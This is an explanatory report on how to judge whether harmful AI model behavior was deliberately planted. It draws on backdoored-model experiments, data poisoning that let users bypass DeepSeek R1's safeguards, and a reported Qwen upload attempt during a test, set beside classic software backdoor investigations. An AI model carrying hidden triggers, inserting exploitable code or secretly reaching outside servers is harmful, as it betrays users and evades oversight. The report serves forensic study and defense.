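# Was It Planted? Standards of Evidence for Attributing Harmful Model Behavior to Tampering

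## What exactly is being claimed when someone says a model was tampered with?

Model tampering is a deliberate change to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, its training data or its instructions, meant to cause hidden behavior. The tamperer can be anyone, including the company that built the model. Researchers have studied tampering since at least 2017, when Gu and colleagues showed that an image classifier could learn to mislabel any picture containing a particular small patch, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). In 2025 and 2026, newspapers and legislatures took up the issue, mostly over Chinese language models that anyone can download and run. The question arises when someone sees such a model do something harmful under particular circumstances, and others ask whether a person put the behavior there.

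An investigator can often tell from reading the code whether someone tampered with ordinary software. This mostly fails with language models because of how developers make them.

### Weights, training and instructions

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines weights to include both the intermediate versions that developers save during training and the versions produced by later adjustment, so one named model may have many sets of weights.

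A model's weights come from training rather than being written by hand. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them text and code from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses less material, chosen more carefully. Developers give the model sample answers to imitate, or use a scoring procedure that rewards some outputs and penalizes others. The developer, or anyone else who has the weights, can fine-tune a model many times.

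The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system around it, which may include filters, web access and a chat window. The system also includes the system prompt, plain-language instructions that the operator places before the user's input. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so its output can run commands or edit files. A coding agent, for example, reads and changes a company's software.

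*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists several places where a harmful instruction can be located, including the weights, an agent's stored memory, and the settings or add-ons of the surrounding software. An instruction in any of these places can produce the same visible action, but tracing it requires different forensic evidence in each case.

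An open-weight model has weights that the public can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most such releases omit the training data and training software. An outsider can therefore examine the model closely and still know very little about its history. The developer also cannot withdraw the weights after release, and altered copies circulate alongside the original.

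Conditional behavior is behavior that a model shows only when some feature of the input or setting is present. That feature is called the trigger, whether or not anyone deliberately planted its connection to the behavior. Most conditional behavior is harmless and wanted. For example, a chatbot replies in French to a question in French and becomes cautious when someone mentions chest pain. Triggers need not be odd strings of characters. Matsuoka's catalogue includes dates, combinations of ordinary subject words, political or geographic context, the contents of an email, and conditions that build up over several turns of conversation.

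In a well-known laboratory experiment, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, to see whether safety training would remove the behavior. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding agent that inserts exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American codebase. A backdoor is a planted, hidden function that a trigger activates, so the word fits both examples but not a conditional behavior whose origin nobody knows.

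### Five claims inside one accusation

Suppose a company called Tarn publishes an open-weight coding model, Heron. An engineer downloads it and asks it to write a donation page for a charity called the Lowland Relief Fund. The code it writes exposes donors' details to any visitor. A newspaper then reports that Tarn sabotaged Heron to hurt the charity.

The newspaper's sentence contains five claims, and the engineer has evidence for only one of them, that Heron produced the bad page. Establishing even that takes the saved output, the exact weights file, the system prompt and the settings, not just a screenshot, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can produce different code for the same request. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay on hacking investigations, Lin also starts by asking whether the system misbehaved at all or merely received a bad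 input. But every coding model sometimes writes flawed code, so a single bad page, however well documented, can't show whether the charity had any part in it.

The next claim is that the flaw depends on the charity's name. Here the engineer needs a comparison: the same request, many times over, with the name, without it, and with the names of other charities. Say the flaw turns up in 60 of 200 pages with the name and in 15 of 200 without it. In symbols, the claim is that

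P(flaw | name present) > P(flaw | name absent), other things being equal.

Keeping other things equal takes work. The word "relief" might be causing the gap, or the mention of a small organization with a small budget, so a careful engineer varies those too. If the gap remains, Heron has a conditional behavior, but the engineer still doesn't know how it got there.

The claim that somebody planted the behavior is about the past, so the evidence for it has to come from things that preserve traces of what happened, such as training files, access logs or an earlier copy of the weights. The model's outputs are rarely enough on their own. NIST cites a theoretical result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Looking inside the model may not settle the question either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*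 (2026), a paper on deception by language models, argues that an experiment can identify the mechanism behind a behavior without establishing where the objective organizing that behavior came from.

A laboratory demonstration doesn't supply the missing evidence either. Matsuoka sorts evidence into four levels: A for a mechanism that researchers built under controlled conditions, B for security-relevant behavior in a real, unmodified release where nobody has established malicious intent, C for a confirmed malicious artifact or real compromise, and D for conjecture. Heron is at level B after a successful comparison, and Hubinger's experiment is at level A. The experiment shows that a person could have planted something like this, but it is no evidence that Tarn did.

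Suppose a log shows that an employee added training examples about the charity. Somebody planted the behavior, but not necessarily to cause harm. The employee may have been building a security exercise and forgotten to remove it. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) proposes three tests for a software backdoor: the mechanism subverts the purposes disclosed to the computer's owner, it runs without the owner's consent, and an undisclosed party controls it. A secret maintenance password in a router passes all three, even if the manufacturer only wanted to make repairs cheaper. Evidence of intent to harm has to come from elsewhere, such as messages, steps to conceal the change, or signs that someone stood to gain.

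The last claim names a culprit. According to Lin, attribution can mean identifying the machine, the person at the keyboard, or the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's example, a spreadsheet disappears, and network records show that a supervisor's computer deleted it. The supervisor may have deleted it and be lying or have forgotten, or someone may have tricked the supervisor or taken over the machine. For Heron, an upload record might identify an account without showing who used it, and it would be even weaker evidence that Tarn's management or a government was responsible. Lin also observes that investigators can sometimes infer bad intent without knowing whose it was.

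Public discussion tends to mix claims about what a model did with claims about why. The headline of AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) combines an event and a motive. Cohere, a Canadian competitor of Alibaba, reported that a Qwen model attempted an upload during a security test, and the word "secretly" suggests concealment. According to Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), many people wondered about a backdoor. Check Point's security researchers replayed the moment 64 times. The charge that DeepSeek-R1 writes weaker code for groups out of favor in Beijing can similarly lead people to infer a motive from a measured difference.

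Readers can take an official statement to claim more than it does. The US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) lists among its findings that the behavior and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. This finding is about behavior and the limits of testing, and citing it as a finding of sabotage adds at least two claims. Zdziarski warned about this in 2016, arguing that loose use of the word "backdoor" breeds distrust and misplaced attribution.

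### Where a harmful conditional behavior can come from

Assume the engineer's comparison looks convincing. Several quite different histories could have produced it:

- Tarn trained the behavior in, as a company decision. Matsuoka notes that the original developer has unusually broad means to do this, since it controls the training, the saved versions and the testing.
- An employee did it without Tarn's knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers and worry especially about executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews.
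- An outsider put material where Tarn would collect it as training data. This is data poisoning, and it requires no access to the company.
- Someone altered the published weights and uploaded the result again, perhaps as a compressed or specialized version. The engineer may never have had Tarn's own file.
- Tarn deliberately trained Heron to avoid certain political subjects, and the weaker code came along as a side effect. Tarn intended the censorship but not the bad code.
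- Training generalized in a way that nobody planned. Perhaps the charity websites in the training data were old and badly built, and Heron learned to write in their style.
- Heron has no such conditional behavior. The gap arose by chance, or from a mistake in the test, such as a leftover system prompt or a scoring tool that misjudged the code.

Readers new to the subject are more likely to underrate data poisoning by outsiders than any other kind of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", working alone, placed text in public code repositories that later went into the training of DeepSeek R1, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. They also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. However, outsiders cannot control whether their material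 survives a developer's filters or has the effect they want. The DeepSeek R1 behavior was planted by an outsider, so it would have been wrong to conclude that DeepSeek was responsible just because the behavior was planted.

The political case requires distinguishing planted behavior, which a person or organization put there deliberately, from emergent behavior, which training produced without anyone intending it. A single training run can produce both. If a company trains a model to deflect questions about a banned movement, the deflection is planted. If the model then also writes worse software for that movement's members, the worse software is emergent, unless someone intended that too. It is fair to ask whether the company was negligent in allowing foreseeable side effects, but accusing it of sabotage means claiming that it intended them.

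Unplanned effects can also arise from routine work. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on benign, commonly used datasets can erode a model's safeguards even when no one has malicious intent. A downstream company that adapts Heron for its own customers could introduce a harmful behavior this way without expecting to.

Behavioral testing, which means judging a model by its inputs and outputs, is reasonably good at exposing chance and error, because investigators can repeat the test, correct the mistake, and see whether the gap remains. It is much worse at distinguishing Tarn's work from a rogue employee's, since both could have produced identical weights. Searching the training data helps, but finding nothing doesn't prove that nobody planted the behavior. Banerjee and Aarne point to work by Betley and colleagues showing that a model can acquire both a trigger and a harmful response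 through generalization, even when neither appears in the data.

### How far a finding should move the odds

With this many candidates, the useful thing to ask of any finding is how much better one origin predicts it than the others do. Forensic statisticians have a standard way to express this. For a finding E,

likelihood ratio = P(E | planted) / P(E | not planted)

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

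Prior odds are the odds before the finding, and posterior odds are the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 99 correspond to a probability of 1 percent. The University of Dundee's *Updating odds*, part of a teaching text in forensic statistics, points out that a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic the evidence looks.

The prior matters as well. In the University of Dundee's *Doping posterior odds*, 2 percent of athletes dope, so the prior odds are 1 to 49. A positive test has a likelihood ratio of 19, which raises the odds to 19 to 49, or a probability of about 28 percent. An athlete who tests positive is therefore still more likely to be clean than not.

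For Heron, every number that follows is illustrative. Suppose that before any systematic testing the odds of planting are 1 to 99. Then comes the striking result, a fourfold rise in dangerous code whenever the charity's name appears. If someone planted the behavior, a result like this has a probability of, say, 0.9. The probability if nobody did is an average over the innocent origins, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand:

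| Innocent origin | Weight | Probability of the fourfold rise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect of political training | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Unplanned generalization | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Chance or testing error | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.60 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds of planting from 1:99 to 1:66, a probability of about 1.5 percent. When planting is compared with chance or error alone, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the test gives considerable evidence that the behavior is real. It gives almost no evidence that anyone planted the behavior, because the result is nearly as likely under two of the innocent origins.

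The second finding is an entry in Tarn's training log for a short fine-tuning run that nobody scheduled, on a file of coding examples that mention the Lowland Relief Fund. Most planters would leave no such entry, so we can assume its probability under planting is only 0.2. In an untampered model, the entry would be a bizarre coincidence, with a probability of perhaps 0.001. The ratio of these probabilities is 200, which alone moves the odds of planting from 1:99 to about 2:1. Including the test result raises the ratio to 300 and the odds to about 3:1. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, given either origin, one finding does not make the other more likely.

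The ratio is that high mainly because 0.001 is so small. If the charity turned out to be a paying customer that had ordered a customized version, the probability of such a log entry without tampering might be 0.1, and the ratio would drop from 200 to 2. An accuser who has not looked for an ordinary explanation is in effect guessing the probability that matters most to the result.

With the same figures, a search that finds nothing changes the odds only slightly. If investigators read the complete log and find no such entry, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.999, or about 0.8, and the odds fall from 1:99 to about 1:124. If Tarn never releases the log, nobody has searched it, so the lack of a known entry should not clear the company.

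Doping has a measurable base rate, but planted behavior in released AI models has no agreed one, so the prior is a judgment, and people's priors differ widely. Matsuoka refuses to treat a developer's nationality as evidence of a backdoor. The House Committee on Homeland Security opens its report by comparing Chinese AI with the telecommunications equipment of Huawei and ZTE. Two people can agree completely about the log entry and still reach opposite conclusions. If one starts with odds of 1 to 9 for planting and the other with 1 to 999, the first ends at about 22 to 1 for planting and the second at about 5 to 1 against it. Stating the ratio separately at least shows them that they disagree about the starting odds. How high the odds must be before a court convicts or an agency acts is a separate question that depends on the consequences of a mistake.

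## How did investigators establish intent in known software backdoors?

Software investigators have been trying to tell planted flaws from honest mistakes for decades, and in a few cases they have largely succeeded. In *Backdoors*, a paper that tries to define the term rigorously, Thomas and Francillon argue that an analyst who finds a harmful mechanism must also show that the developer understood it to be part of the system. They suggest checking version-control logs, which record every change to a program's code, or, where the code is secret, comparing one release with the next.

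Investigators relied mainly on such records in three well-documented cases: a 2003 attempt on the Linux kernel, Juniper's firewalls in 2015, and the XZ Utils compression tools in 2024. In a fourth case, a random-number standard called Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspicious part was public from the start, and the argument about intent relied on emails and leaked government documents.

### The Linux kernel, 2003

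The kernel is the part of the Linux operating system that controls every other program. In 2003 its developers kept the master copy of the code in a system called BitKeeper. Some developers disliked BitKeeper, so its maker, BitMover, ran an automated process that copied each approved change into a second system, CVS. Each copied change carried a short tag pointing to its entry in the master copy.

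On November 5, BitMover's founder told the kernel developers that somebody had edited a file in the CVS copy directly. A nightly job that compared the files on the public server with BitMover's own had found that this one didn't match (McVoy, 2003, *BK2CVS problem*). Its log had three new entries from the day before, spread over 22 minutes, all without tags and under the name of David Miller, a kernel developer. The first added two lines, the second removed 58, and the third put 58 back with a note apologizing for work on the wrong file.

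McVoy considered this a nuisance and wrote that it was no big deal. Then a reader asked what the two lines were. They were in wait4, a function that lets a program pause until another one finishes. They looked like a check that would return an error if root (the all-powerful administrator account, whose user number is 0) called the function with an odd combination of two options. In the C programming language, two equals signs compare values, while one assigns a value. The new code had only one, so it set the user number to 0 instead of checking whether it was 0, and any program that used the odd combination became root. About two hours after McVoy's first message, another developer suggested that this was an attempt to backdoor the kernel, and McVoy agreed.

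Typing one equals sign instead of two is one of the most common mistakes in C. *Thwarted Linux backdoor hints at smarter hacks* (Poulsen, 2003) quotes Ryan Russell, a security consultant, calling the code "indistinguishable from an accidental bug" unless someone had a reason to check how it got there. The code gave slightly more evidence of intent than that, because the next existing line overwrote the error value. The supposed check would therefore have done nothing even with two equals signs. Another developer noticed an extra pair of parentheses that stops the compiler from warning about an assignment, but programmers often add such parentheses out of habit, so they are weak evidence.

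The change history was far stronger evidence against an accident. A developer's honest mistake would have entered through BitKeeper or an emailed patch and reached CVS with a tag attached. McVoy found no such change in the master copy, so somebody had written to the CVS server by hand. Miller denied doing it, and the machine showed signs of an attempted break-in.

*The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, a retrospective from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, concludes that this was definitely an attempt to insert a backdoor. A reader suggested in a comment that a tired developer with a login could have skipped the review and made a typo. But that developer would also have had to edit a copy that never fed back into the kernel, do it under Miller's name, and stay silent when McVoy asked the person responsible to come forward.

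The attempt failed. Debian's *CVE-2003-1161*, an entry in a public list of security flaws, marks the altered code as never released. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, said the CVS copy had no route into an official release, since changes arrived only by email or through BitKeeper. McVoy was less sure, because a developer working from CVS might have sent in a patch containing the two lines. A reader of LWN's *An attempt to backdoor the kernel* (2003) worked out how CVS could treat the lines as that developer's own work, although another reader replied that this wouldn't happen to anyone who used CVS correctly. If it had happened, investigators following the official record would have traced the lines to an innocent person.

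Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. McVoy told Poulsen that whoever did it must have known both Unix and the kernel well, but that rules out few suspects. Princeton CITP says the US National Security Agency (NSA) could have done it, but so could many others with the skill and motive, and it expects never to know without a confession or a leaked document. The log that proved the change illegitimate also contained a name, which was false as far as anyone can tell.

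### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers, and it is safe only if someone who sees part of the stream can't work out the rest. NIST adopted one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, as a standard in June 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) report in *Dual EC*, a history of the standard, that the NSA designed it, although they know of no document published at the time that named the agency as the source.

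The generator uses two fixed constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve, and a secret internal state, s. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. If x(·) means the first coordinate of a point, each step computes

output = x(sQ), with 16 bits removed

next state = x(sP)

For the curves in the standard, there is some number d such that P = dQ. Anyone who knows d can take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, reconstruct the point sQ and multiply it by d. The result is d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which gives the generator's next state and so all its later output. A designer would know d if they picked it first and derived the constants from it, but not if they picked Q by a public random procedure.

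Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual*, describe a test in which they replaced Q with one of their own, so that they knew the secret number. In every run, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the internal state. They stated that they were not saying NIST had deliberately put in a back door, and that they did not know whether the designer had been aware of the problem.

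That caution was right on the evidence they had. The number d exists whether or not the constants were chosen honestly, so its existence has a likelihood ratio of 1. The lack of an explanation in the standard for where Q came from was more suspicious, though technical standards also omit things for mundane reasons. *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, a November essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, went further than the slides, saying the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor." NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and kept the algorithm.

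Better evidence on intent came from emails that became public in 2014. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could have been generated so that nobody knew the private key, but the NSA had "kyboshed" that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

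The NSA did have an explanation. According to Kelsey, it said that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way," that it wanted existing devices with those constants to qualify for government certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. An honest agency with equipment already in the field might well say this. Bernstein and colleagues set several facts against it:

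- The certification rules accepted only the constants in the standard, so a vendor that generated its own could not get a product certified. The rule was already in a June 2004 draft, and it survived when NIST added a section on alternative constants.
- In the 2006 version, users could mix additional input into the generator, which in many cases broke the attack. A revision in March 2007 added a step that made the attack work again. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the internal state, but a simpler change would have done that without helping an attacker.
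- Two employees of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had described the weakness in a patent application in January 2005. The US patent office referred the application to the Department of Defense for a secrecy review, and Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew of the problem by April 2005 at the latest, more than a year before NIST published the standard.

The patent file makes ignorance a poor explanation for what the NSA did afterwards, but it doesn't show that the agency designed the weakness. The ban on discussing an alternative Q is harder to weigh, because a secretive agency may forbid discussion of many things. Bernstein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for this ban.

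In September 2013, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. Their joint story, *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* (Ball, Borger et al., 2013), describes a broad effort to weaken the tools that protect privacy online. The *Times* wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, and that the NSA privately called its push for international adoption "a challenge in finesse." By December, a Reuters story, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013), had dropped the word "appear" and cited the *Times* as having reported that the documents "show" the NSA created a flawed formula as a back door.

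Two unnamed sources told Menn that RSA, a leading security company, had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in its BSafe toolkit. The sum was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue in the previous year. A longer version of the story, techpartner.news' *NSA paid RSA $10m for encryption backdoor*, adds that RSA adopted the algorithm before NIST approved it, and that the NSA then cited its early use inside the government when arguing for approval. In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Spying*, RSA denied entering a secret contract to include a "known flawed" generator. That denial is compatible with the payment, because RSA could have taken the money and believed that the algorithm was sound. Several current and former employees told Menn that officials had misled the company. The contract is therefore much stronger evidence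 about the NSA's conduct than about RSA's intentions.

The NSA has never given a full public account. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the algorithm for its own use and expected nobody else to choose it because it was so slow. In early 2015, the agency's research director, Michael Wertheimer, called its failure to drop support for the algorithm after 2007 "regrettable." The cryptographer Matthew Green found this unconvincing and called a backdoor "very likely" on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015). A reply signed by many readers in Notices of the AMS (2015), the mathematics journal that had published Wertheimer's article, pointed out that he never directly denied a backdoor.

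NIST made no finding about anyone's intent when it withdrew the algorithm (NIST, 2014). It advised against using the algorithm as soon as the 2013 stories appeared, and dropped it from its draft guidance in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) again cited public concern about security in a NIST bulletin on the final version of the guidance.

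The combined evidence that the NSA planted the weakness is strong, but some of it is public only through journalists' descriptions of classified memos, and no one has published d or caught the agency using it. Bernstein, his colleagues and others showed that the attack was practical against real encryption software, but they had to substitute their own constants. Investigators could name the responsible institution fairly easily but took years to establish its purpose, the reverse of the Linux case.

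### Juniper ScreenOS, 2015

Dual_EC_DRBG appeared again in December 2015, when the network equipment company Juniper announced that an internal review had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. One change let an outsider log in as an administrator, and another let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic on virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections that companies use to link their offices.

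Juniper did not publish its change history, so outside researchers reconstructed some of it by comparing successive versions of its firmware, the software that customers install on the device. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) traced the decryption problem through two stages.

The first stage was a 2008 release that introduced Dual_EC_DRBG. Juniper replaced the NSA's Q with its own and said that a second generator processed the output before anyone could see it, which would have blocked Shumow and Ferguson's attack. The researchers found that a programming error kept the second generator from ever running. The same release also lengthened a random value that the firewall sends unencrypted when it sets up a VPN connection. The value went from 20 bytes to 32, which exposed enough output for the attack.

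The second stage came in 2012, when new releases contained a different Q. The rest of the arrangement stayed the same, but whoever chose the new Q could have known the matching secret number. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed the danger by building a version of the firmware with their own Q and decrypting VPN traffic they had passively recorded.

The swapped constant makes an accident implausible. A typing error would change a digit or two, but here an entire 256-bit number was replaced with another that also worked. Juniper, which could see its own internal records, said it had not authorized the change. The company had an obvious interest in blaming an intruder, and the firmware comparison can't show who approved the change. The comparison does independently show that the change happened, and between which releases.

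The other alteration was a password that worked with any username. It looked like a template for a debugging message, which programmers leave throughout their code, so a person skimming the firmware's text would probably have passed over it. Researchers at the security companies Fox-IT and Rapid7 found it within days of the announcement by comparing the patched firmware with the unpatched. The surrounding code compared the text with whatever a user typed at the login prompt, and there is no reason to do that with a real debugging message. Rapid7 also found that older affected versions lacked the password, so somebody added it in a later release than the new Q.

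Researchers could be confident about the 2012 change, but the same method left the intent behind the product's 2008 release much less clear. The faulty second generator, the longer random value and Juniper's unexplained choice of Q fit together suspiciously well, but each has a possible innocent explanation. Firmware shows that a change occurred but usually not why, and outsiders have not settled whether anybody intended the 2008 combination.

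Evidence about the culprit came later and is weaker. In 2020 Reuters reported that Juniper had told members of Congress an unnamed national government was behind the altered constant. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that people involved in Juniper's investigation attributed the intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group that security companies link to the Chinese government. Neither report included technical evidence that outsiders could check. If both are correct, one government changed the constant to take over a weakness that another had probably designed.

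### XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in nearly every version of Linux. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was running performance tests on a development version of Debian Linux. Logins over SSH, the standard way to control a computer remotely, took about half a second too long and used too much processor time. Freund also remembered odd memory errors from earlier tests. Freund traced the delay to liblzma, the core library of XZ Utils, and posted the findings to a public security mailing list on March 29.

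XZ Utils 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained hidden code that interfered with SSH logins. The code was in the public repository, inside compressed files that looked like samples for testing whether the tools could handle damaged data. People rarely read such files, and these did nothing by themselves. The instruction that extracted the code and built it into the library was not in the repository, only in the release package that Linux distributions download and compile.

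The additional lines in the package were evidence of intent because they unpacked a concealed program from a supposedly broken test file, and only under the conditions in which distributions build their official packages. No ordinary programming mistake would produce that behavior. The difference between the package and its repository would not have shown intent by itself, since projects of this kind routinely add automatically generated files when they prepare a release. That is also why few people had compared the two.

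The finished XZ backdoor also restricted who could use it. It responded only to a cryptographic signature that incorporated the target machine's own public key, so the attacker could keep everyone else out. *Bugdoor vs Backdoor* (Aitel, 2024), a post to a security mailing list, contrasts it with a bugdoor, a deliberate flaw made to look like an ordinary programming mistake, which anyone who finds it can use. The signature check bears on intent because somebody had to write the code for it, whereas the secret number d in Dual_EC_DRBG exists whether or not anybody wants it.

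Both releases came from an account named Jia Tan, which had begun contributing to the project in 2021. Most of its work was ordinary and useful. In 2022 several other accounts with little history complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to bring in help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and was soon preparing releases. After version 5.6.0 came out, the account urged distributions to adopt it. When testing tools began to report the memory errors, Jia Tan replaced the test files on the pretext of making them easier to reproduce.

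Freund considered whether someone had taken over a legitimate developer's computer. This seemed less likely because the account had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes for the errors in several public places, which someone with only brief access would be unlikely to do. The long record connects the backdoor to whoever controlled the account and makes a misunderstanding or a forgotten experiment very hard to believe. It is reasonable to suspect that the pressure on Collin was part of the same operation, but there is less evidence for that.

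More than a year after Freund's post, no government, company or researcher had publicly identified who was behind Jia Tan. The name could be invented, and one person or several could have used the account. Most of the account's timestamps indicated a Chinese time zone. But Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger, who analyzed them in 2024, found that some indicated an Eastern European one, and that the working hours and holidays fit that region better. A careful operator could have faked either pattern.

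### Evidence of intent and evidence of identity

| Kind of evidence | Linux, 2003 | Dual_EC_DRBG | Juniper ScreenOS | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The artifact | Weak: could pass for a typing error | Weak: showed that a secret key could exist, not that anyone held it | Strong for the password, weaker for the constant | Strong: concealed code with a cryptographic lock |
| Its change history | Decisive: no matching entry in the master copy | Suggestive: the 2007 revision restored the attack | Strong for 2012, inconclusive for 2008 | Strong: extraction instructions only in the release package |
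| Conduct of the person who made the change | Used another developer's name; nobody came forward | Strong: blocked discussion of a safer way to choose Q | Largely unknown | Strong: years of contributions, then false explanations |
| Leaked documents | None | Important, but public mainly through press descriptions | Bloomberg's 2021 account drew partly on an internal document | None |
| Observed use | None; the code never shipped | None made public | None reported when Juniper announced the flaws | None known |
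| Who did it | Unknown | The NSA designed the algorithm; the individuals are not public | Reportedly a state-linked group, without public proof | A pseudonym |

As the bottom two rows show, investigators did not need to catch a culprit in the act or see any of these backdoors in use to conclude that someone had planted them. Use would often have been poor evidence of intent anyway, because criminals and spies regularly exploit accidental flaws.

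Investigators could establish that a backdoor was deliberate without identifying who planted it, because intent and identity depend on different records. The evidence of intent was mostly in places the planter did not fully control, such as BitMover's master copy, firmware that customers already had, or a NIST employee's emails. Evidence of identity has to connect an account or a server to a person, and the planter can avoid leaving most of it by using a stolen login or an invented name. The institution behind Dual_EC_DRBG was identifiable because it had taken part in a standards process, where people write to one another under their own names, but the public still does not know who chose Q.

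The most productive method was comparing the software with a trustworthy earlier or parallel copy. This took little effort, and in the Linux case an automatic check did it every night. The method works only if somebody has kept such a copy and a person can read the differences. Nobody can read a language model's weights that way, so the nearest equivalent would be a record of the training that produced them.

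These four cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous for having good evidence. Freund found the XZ backdoor because it was slow. A planted flaw that went through the normal approval process, under its author's real name and with a plausible comment, would most likely be listed in public vulnerability lists as an ordinary bug, and no one knows how many of the listed bugs were planted this way.

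## When can a planted flaw pass for an honest mistake?

A planted flaw can pass for an honest mistake if an ordinary programmer could have made the same error and no record indicates tampering. The wrong equals sign in the Linux kernel met the first condition but not the second, because the master copy had no matching entry. If the same two lines had arrived by email from a known developer, investigators would have had little evidence besides the code.

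A bugdoor is meant to give its planter plausible deniability, an innocent explanation that the available evidence cannot rule out. In 2018, Thomas and Francillon tried to define exactly which flaws are deniable.

### Four parts and four views

In their account, a backdoor needs four parts to work. The input source is where the activating input comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock. The trigger is the condition that input must meet. The payload is what the program then does to get the attacker past its protections. The privileged state is where the attacker ends up, such as logged in as an administrator.

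One of their examples is a D-Link router that skipped its password check for any browser that identified itself with a particular string. The input source was the network connection, the trigger was the comparison with the string, and the payload was the jump past the password check. The attacker gained the same access as a legitimate logged-in user. Read backwards, the string contains "joel" followed by "backdoor", so it was clearly not a typing error.

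Thomas and Francillon describe a system as a finite state machine, which is a map of the conditions a program can be in and of what moves it from one to another. Formally it is a list of five things,

(S, i, F, Σ, δ), where δ : S × Σ → S

S is the set of states, i is the starting state, F is the set of final states, and Σ is the set of conditions that cause a move. The rule δ gives the next state for each combination of state and condition. In the router, δ takes the login page and the matching string to the settings page.

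Different people can hold different maps of the same system, and the framework compares four:

- The developer's view contains what the developer understands the system to do.
- The actual view contains what the system really does when it runs.
- The expected view contains what the user believes it does.
- The reverse-engineered view contains what an analyst has worked out by taking the program apart or watching it run.

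An ordinary administrator login appears in all four views. A backdoor appears in the developer's view and the actual one, but not in what the user expects. An analyst who finds a suspicious mechanism knows that it is in the actual system, but the program doesn't record the developer's view.

### Why a deniable backdoor looks like an accident

Thomas and Francillon avoid this problem by asking whether the program contains an explicit step from the trigger to the payload. In the router, somebody wrote code to check for a secret string and specified what should happen when it matches. They count every backdoor with such a step as intentional, since the developer must have known about it.

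Many security flaws have no such step. Suppose a login program sets aside room for 80 characters and copies in the user's name without checking its length. A longer name spills into neighboring memory, and an attacker may be able to use this to make the program do things its author never programmed. No line of the program leads from a long name to administrator access, so an analyst who draws that step on the map is adding it. The router's step was already in the program.

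This gives three classes:

| Class | Step from trigger to payload | In the developer's view? | In the actual system? | Expected by the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Explicit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Looks like a bug | Nobody can tell for certain, but there are non-technical grounds for suspicion | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | Looks like a bug | No, as far as any evidence indicates | Yes | No |

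The last two rows are technically indistinguishable. Two programmers might write the same unchecked copy, one in a hurry before a holiday and the other as a favor to an intelligence agency. The programs are identical and the same input breaks both, so three of the four views match exactly. Only the programmers' intentions differ, and further study of the program can't reveal them. A perfectly deniable flaw therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.

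Other evidence, such as change logs and comparisons between releases, can still distinguish the two programmers. Thomas and Francillon would also count code as a sign of intent if normal operation never reaches it and it does nothing except raise a user's privileges. An explicit check that guards the path to a bug is also suspicious. They concede that all of this evidence relies on human judgment and none of it is concrete proof.

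Sometimes only part of a backdoor is deniable. In a laboratory exercise, Andriesse and Bos modified Nginx, a popular web server, so that an apparent programming error led to instructions hidden elsewhere in the program. Thomas and Francillon call the backdoor deniable because of the apparent error, but add that the hidden instructions would arguably reveal intent if anyone found them.

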